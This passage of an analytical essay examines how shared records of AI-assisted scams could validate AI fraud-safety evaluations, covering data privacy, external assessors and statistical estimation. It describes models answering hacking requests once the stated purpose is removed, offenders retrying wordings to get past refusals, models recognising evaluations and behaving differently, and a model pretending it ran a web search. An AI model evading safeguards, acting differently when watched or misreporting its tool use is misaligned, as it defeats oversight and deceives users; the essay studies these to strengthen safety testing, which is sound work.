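Besides training its fraud-detection model by federated learning, Swift tested a way for banks to check each other's information on suspicious accounts in real time while keeping customers' data private. This is closer to what the bank and the messaging app need in the invented case, but Swift's announcement gives no measure of how well it worked. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions. The BIS Innovation Hub also plans real-world trials in a second phase of Aurora, which began in July 2025, but there seem to be no results yet.

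Singapore may produce the first useful figures from real payments. In November 2026, *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the five banks had begun pooling their data. Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* that MAS will start a study in early 2027 to design a system for the whole industry.

All four projects analyze payments, and none has tested whether a bank's records can be matched with an AI developer's chat logs, as a shared incident corpus would require.

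### What to do with the conversations

Scam conversations are harder to protect than phone numbers because personal details can appear anywhere in the text. The conversations could also help offenders. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, faced both problems when they built Counter-Scam with data from the South Korean police. The system uses several AI agents to warn people about scams, summarize emergency calls so that banks can freeze accounts quickly, and help investigators connect cases.

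The team worked with 37 experts in general policing, criminal investigation, cyber fraud investigation and policy analysis. The experts helped design the agents, judged whether the tasks were realistic and labeled data. Their fields did not include banking or telecommunications, although the system relies on banks to freeze accounts.

Counter-Scam's data cover about 185,300 cases, including some 14,000 real scam phone calls and 25,000 text messages that victims reported. Most of the rest, about 144,000, are descriptions of crimes from legal datasets, with some artificial cases added. The collection therefore contains far fewer than 185,300 full incident records.

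The team does not release real scam conversations, because offenders could use them to write new scripts or steal victims' information. It releases harmless conversations instead, along with official texts such as legal summaries. Developers can use the harmless conversations to train a detector to recognize normal calls, which should reduce false alarms. But outside researchers cannot use them to study how scammers persuade people, or to check the team's results on the real calls.

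Kim and colleagues also trained software to find 23 kinds of detail in a text, including account numbers, dates, sums of money, malicious links and false names. It distinguishes victims from offenders' invented identities, so it could remove the woman's name from a chat but keep "Daniel Marsh". It could also fill in several fields of an incident record, but none of the 23 labels covers the use of AI.

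The best model scored 0.94 out of 1 for account numbers, dates and sums of money, 0.92 for ordinary names and 0.54 for malicious links. It did much better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, but those models are now old and were not trained on the police data. Kim and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the results. Even software that missed only 5% of names would expose 500 people in 10,000 conversations with one victim each.

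In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose curated datasets of real AI incidents that cover different types of incident, the roles of the people involved and the outcomes, in a form that lets researchers compare them. They also propose standard reports for near misses, which in fraud could include a victim hanging up before paying. To protect contributors, they suggest removing identities, combining records and controlling access.

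These proposals are compatible with the Korean rule if the public dataset contains only each record's fields and a trusted holder keeps the conversations. Even the fields could identify someone. A relative who knew that a woman had lost exactly $24,000 in five payments could recognize her case, so the public version might give the loss as "$20,000 to $30,000" and show only the month of the first payment. Approved researchers could apply to see the exact figures.

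## Whether shared incident records could validate safety evaluations

Researchers with access to exact figures from several industries could compare them with the results of safety evaluations. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers seldom check benchmarks, the standard task sets used to score AI models, against the real outcomes that the scores should represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

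"Validating" a fraud test could mean answering any of four questions, and each needs different records:

| Question | Records needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Do the test tasks resemble real misuse? | What offenders asked for, including in dull cases | AI developers |
| Do the scores predict real misuse? | Confirmed cases per model, number of accounts, share of cases that the developer detects | AI developers, with outside records to check detection |
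| Do safeguards that pass tests hold in use? | Refusals, repeated attempts, dates of the first misuse, the ban and the first payment | AI developers and banks |
| How much harm did AI add? | Losses from comparable scams with and without AI, and failed attempts | Banks and platforms, with developers to confirm the use of AI |

A shared incident corpus would probably help most with the question about resemblance and least with the one about added harm.

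### Whether test tasks resemble real misuse

Some safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. But offenders in the scam networks that OpenAI banned mostly wanted translation and routine writing, which a model has no reason to refuse unless it knows what the text is for. A model could therefore refuse every request in such a test and still write all of a scammer's messages.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, measured a similar mismatch in tests of hacking. They wrote 100 requests for help with single steps of an attack, based on a public catalog of attackers' methods. They worded each request once with its purpose, such as debugging code for "HTML smuggling" (hiding a malicious file inside a web page), and once without it, asking only what was wrong with the code. For comparison, they also used 40 openly criminal requests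 from HarmBench, a public test set.

| Model | Answered HarmBench requests | Answered when the purpose was stated | Answered neutral requests | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 92% of the requests for help with hacking in HarmBench, but only 7% of neutral requests. Its answers to the other 93% were not necessarily safety failures, because a system administrator might ask the same things, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that refusing would often be excessive. The models are also about two years old. The results are better evidence that refusal is the wrong safeguard to test for requests like these. A more realistic fraud test would run a full account history of harmless-looking requests and check whether the developer's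 monitoring detected the pattern.

A realistic task can still be graded by the wrong standard. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most susceptible people reply. If he is right, tests that score emails higher for being convincing reward a quality that some scammers avoid. Incident records could help settle this for a particular type of scam by linking the wording of messages to the payments that followed. Platforms would also have to count the people who received a message and ignored it.

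Incident records could supply the test tasks for safety evaluations. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method that could be adapted for this. Experts in US financial services suggested six uses of AI, including drafting suspicious activity reports and supporting call center staff. For each use, they filled in a worksheet on its users, intended outcomes, likely effects and measures of success. A language model then expanded the six uses into 107 test scenarios, writing titles and descriptions first, then details such as benefits and risks, and finally full narratives with a goal for the evaluation. People reviewed the model's work at each stage.

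All six are legitimate uses, but testers could replace the worksheets with incident records. The record of the Marsh case would give them three tasks: inventing an adviser, writing a month of posts, and answering three weeks of pasted messages. The language model could then vary the victim's language or the type of investment. Reviewers with experience of real cases would have to check that the variations were still plausible.

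Incident records could also show how much each task should count. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate matters much more for a common type of request than for a rare one. Imagine a model that helps with 90% of scammers' translation requests, 20% of their requests for forged documents and 5% of their requests for malicious software. If each type counts equally, the model helps with 38% of requests. If incident records show that the three types make up 80%, 15% and 5% of misuse, the figure is about twice as high:

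0.80 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% + 0.05 × 5% = 75%

Weights taken from threat reports would be wrong, because developers choose unusual cases for those reports. Common requests are not always the most harmful, since one forged passport could earn an offender more than a hundred translations would. But even rough counts can reveal gaps in a test. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their three fraud scenarios left out document forgery, which accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts.

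Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found that benchmarks are less useful for evaluating systems in use than they are supposed to be. They argue for integrating benchmarks with real deployments. They also report that graders disagree about what counts as unsafe. Shared incident records would not remove that difficulty, since fraud teams would also have to agree on what makes a scam AI-assisted.

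### Whether scores predict misuse

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether it can forecast a model's behavior before release. OpenAI took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the newer model's release, OpenAI ran the same graders on real conversations with it.

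Across three models, the forecast and actual rates, compared on a logarithmic scale, had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also compared the new method with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, using categories that both covered and that had become at least 1.5 times more or less common. The new method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The usual test was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

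The correlation makes the forecasts look better than they were, because types of misbehavior that were common in one model tended to stay common in the next. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was in forecasting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high.

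The study measured what models wrote, not whether anyone was harmed. It also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, API use, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful offender could be in any of these groups. The same graders produced both the forecast and the result, so the two figures could agree even if the graders missed the same scams both times.

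Researchers outside OpenAI can run a weaker version of the test with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's recent data. WildChat's users agreed to have their chats published, so probably few of them were planning a fraud.

To check a fraud test, researchers would need confirmed fraud cases for each model, and raw counts of those can rank the models in the wrong order:

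| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected cases per million accounts | 50 | 30 |
| Share of cases the developer detects | 50% | 20% |
| True cases per million accounts | 50 ÷ 0.50 = 100 | 30 ÷ 0.20 = 150 |

If a test before release had found model B more useful for fraud, the test would have been right, but it would look wrong when compared with the raw counts. Developers would also look worse on raw counts if they improved their detection. If model B's developer raised its detection rate from 20% to 60%, its count would rise from 30 to 90 with no change in the amount of fraud.

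Researchers would rarely know a detection rate exactly. If model A's rate could be from 40% to 60%, its true number of cases is between 83 and 125. If model B's rate could be from 15% to 30%, its true number is between 100 and 200. These ranges overlap, so the researchers could not be sure whether offenders misused model A or model B more.

A developer could use other companies' records to estimate its detection rate. Banks and platforms might confirm 200 scams without the developer's help and trace them to accounts that used model A. If the developer had already flagged the accounts behind 100 of those scams, its detection rate would be about 50%. The estimate would apply only to scams that leave some detail for companies to match, such as a phone number.

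### Estimating how many operations nobody found

Ecologists use a related method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 8% of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 8% of all the fish in the lake.

Lists of scam operations can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a developer lists 400 operations that it found in a year, a platform lists 1,000, and 80 operations are on both lists. The developer found 8% of the platform's operations. If it also found 8% of all operations, the total is:

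400 × 1,000 ÷ 80 = 5,000

The two lists together contain only 1,320 different operations, so neither company would know about the other 3,680.

But perhaps 40 of the 80 matches exist only because the platform tipped off the developer, as WhatsApp did in the Poipet case. Those matches say nothing about how many operations the developer finds by itself. Without them, the developer's list has 360 operations and there are 40 matches:

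360 × 1,000 ÷ 40 = 9,000

Sharing signals can therefore bias this kind of estimate. The more often companies warn each other, the more their lists overlap and the lower the estimated total. Each incident record should also state how the company first learned of the case, so that analysts can correct for this. The correction would still be approximate, because a developer may not know whether it would eventually have found an operation without the tip.

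The method depends on several assumptions:

- The lists are independent, so appearing on one does not make an operation more likely to appear on the other.
- Every operation has a similar chance of detection. If large, careless gangs are easier for both companies to find, there will be too many matches and the estimate will be too low.
- The companies match operations correctly. If they overlooked 20 matches and the true number was 100, the first estimate should have been 4,000.
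- The same operations exist throughout the period. Gangs that split up or start again under a new name violate this.
- Both lists cover the same kind of operation.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for AI-assisted fraud because platforms usually cannot tell whether an offender used a model, or which one. If only 500 of the platform's 1,000 operations used the developer's model, and all 400 of the developer's operations were active on the platform, the estimate would be 400 × 500 ÷ 80 = 2,500.

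A third list, perhaps from banks, would let researchers compare the totals from each pair of lists. Large differences would show that some assumption was wrong. Similar totals would be reassuring, but all three lists could still be missing the same quiet operations.

### Whether safeguards hold in use

An offender can try again after a model refuses a request. If a safeguard stops 95% of harmful requests and an offender tries 20 wordings, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed. The real chance could be lower if the developer bans the account after repeated refusals, or higher if the offender learns from each refusal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that refusal rates may reveal little about how a system performs in long conversations or with people who adapt.

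A developer's own logs could show how many attempts offenders make and what happens after a refusal. Combining them with a bank's records would give a more useful measure, the share of known scams in which the developer banned the offender before the first victim paid. Neither company could calculate this alone, because the developer lacks the payment dates and the bank lacks the ban dates. In the invented case, the ban came 55 days after the woman's first payment.

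The corpus would also need cases where a safeguard worked. If it contained only completed scams, every safeguard in it would have failed, and researchers could not tell how many offenders gave up after a refusal. Developers would have to contribute stopped attempts, including ones that never reached a victim.

Models that recognize a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from evaluations or from real users. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real ones. Those tests covered coding, mathematics and deceptive behavior, so the figure for fraud tests could differ. Conversations that began with real users' messages were much harder to tell from ordinary use. This is another reason to build fraud tests from what offenders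 typed, provided testers remove victims' details first.

### How much harm AI added

Records of AI-assisted scams cannot establish uplift by themselves, however many there are, because none of them shows what would have happened without AI. Even a complete record of the Marsh case could not show whether the offender would otherwise have copied an old script, hired a translator or given up.

National trends offer a crude comparison. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected that if chatbots had made phishing much easier, reports of it would have risen sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI saw no notable increase in phishing complaints between 2022 and 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing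 emails is probably not what limits the number of attacks.

This is weak evidence that chatbots made no difference. Offenders may have adopted them slowly, or used them to take more money with the same number of messages. But if the explanation for the drop is correct, the loss of a supplier of free domains affected phishing more visibly than chatbots did. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that risk assessments measure how well attackers could do a task without AI, and compare AI with the tools attackers already have.

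A new model's release can provide a better comparison if it affects some potential victims more than others. Suppose a model is the first to write well in a certain language. Over the next year, quarterly scam losses among speakers of that language rise from $10 million to $15 million. Among speakers of a similar language that older models already wrote well, they rise from $10 million to $12 million. The new model's apparent effect is $3 million a quarter, assuming that losses in the two groups would otherwise have risen equally. However, one large gang shifting its scams from one group to the other could produce the same result.

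Account bans happen more often than major releases, so they could provide many small comparisons. A busy developer will ban some operations weeks before others. If the order does not depend on how much the operations earn, researchers could compare the income of banned and not-yet-banned operations during those weeks, using payments to mule accounts that banks have linked to each operation. Suppose average monthly income falls from $100,000 to $75,000 at the banned operations and to $95,000 at those not yet banned. The bans would seem to have reduced income by $20,000 per operation each month.

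That figure could be lower than AI's full contribution because a banned offender may switch to another chatbot the same day. It could also be too high, because a ban warns offenders that someone is watching, and they might stop for a while even if they could manage without AI. Developers may also alert a platform, which then closes the offender's other accounts. Researchers would have to separate cases where the developer shared signals from those where it only banned the account.

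However, the effect of a ban after offenders have switched to other chatbots is more relevant for judging one developer's safeguards. If a ban hardly reduces a gang's takings because five other chatbots will do the same work, stricter rules at one company will prevent little fraud. Developers should not delay bans to create a comparison, because the delay would harm victims.

### Objections to using a corpus this way

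Offenders change their methods, so tests built from last year's incidents may be out of date. Mai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own fixed prompts. Frequent updates would help, and the corpus could also show how quickly a test loses accuracy. Researchers could build a test from 2026 incidents, check its predictions against incidents from 2027 and 2028, and replace it when it became too inaccurate. Annual averages might hide changes within a year. In the study by Williams and colleagues, misbehavior rates for the typical category varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next.

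The lack of developers' records for open-weight models is a more serious gap. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect more attackers to use open-weight models if these keep up with commercial ones, because their safeguards are easier to bypass. That shift could make a commercial developer's safeguards look more effective than they are. If new safeguards reduced fraud on its service from 100 cases a month to 60, but offenders committed the other 40 with an open-weight model instead, victims would be no better off.

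The developer's own records would show a 40% improvement. Banks and platforms would still see the victims of all 100 scams, so this objection is a stronger argument against relying on developers alone than against pooling records. However, the pooled records would usually list the model behind those 40 scams as unknown. Police who seize a gang's computers could sometimes identify it, but the gangs they catch might not be typical.

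Tests built from the corpus could also leak into training data. A model might then learn to refuse the exact requests in the test without becoming safer in general. Mai and colleagues limit this risk by giving their prompts only to verified researchers on request. A trusted holder could also keep some cases secret, or test each model on incidents that occurred after its training. If a model resisted 95% of the published requests but only 80% of comparable new ones, leakage would be a likely explanation. Developers would still have good reason to train on some real cases, because doing so could make their models safer, but the tests would have to use different cases.

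There are also few leading models to compare, so a worthless test could appear to work by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a test that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching their true ranking by misuse. If researchers tried ten such tests, the chance that at least one matched would be about 35%. They should therefore choose a test and publish its predictions before they see the incident data.

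Dividing the data more finely would also help. Williams and colleagues obtained 60 comparisons from three models by looking at 20 categories of misbehavior in each. Fraud researchers could similarly divide their data by type of scam or by language. These comparisons would not be fully independent, since weak monitoring at one developer would affect every type of scam on its service. A few dozen comparisons could show that a test is badly wrong, but would be poor evidence of a small difference between two models.

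### Assessors inside the developers

Outside experts could instead study the records at the organizations that hold them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish all its safety information because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. METR will publish its own risk assessments.

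Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data. METR may say whether it considers a removal justified.

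For fraud, this arrangement would avoid many of the privacy problems of pooling. An assessor could read the chat logs inside the company, compare offenders' requests with the tasks in its safety tests, and publish only totals. The assessor could also estimate the developer's detection rate by looking for fraud in accounts that nobody had flagged. A random sample would be inefficient, since at 100 cases per million accounts, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one case. Sampling more heavily from suspicious accounts, such as those used to translate many messages about payments, and then correcting for the imbalance would work better.

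Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because many risks depend on how a company monitors the model and responds to problems. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the point applies well to fraud, where detection often depends on monitoring whole accounts.

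In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which excludes fraud by customers. The project most similar to validating a fraud test is a six-week review by Transluce. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation by the model itself.

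Assessors with inside access also face limits on what they can publish. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

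METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers advance faster. Fraud totals would help competitors much less, so a report on misuse might lose less of its evidence.

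Some critics doubt that the assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. These are good reasons not to treat an assessor as a regulator, but they matter less for a narrow task, such as counting fraud cases by a published method, if a second assessor can repeat the count.

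METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle apply one definition of a fraud case at both. The two companies' figures would then be easier to compare than the totals in their threat reports. Assessors at an AI developer cannot see what victims lost, but they could use private set intersection to count how many banned accounts match a bank's confirmed fraud cases, without any customer's record leaving the developer or the bank.
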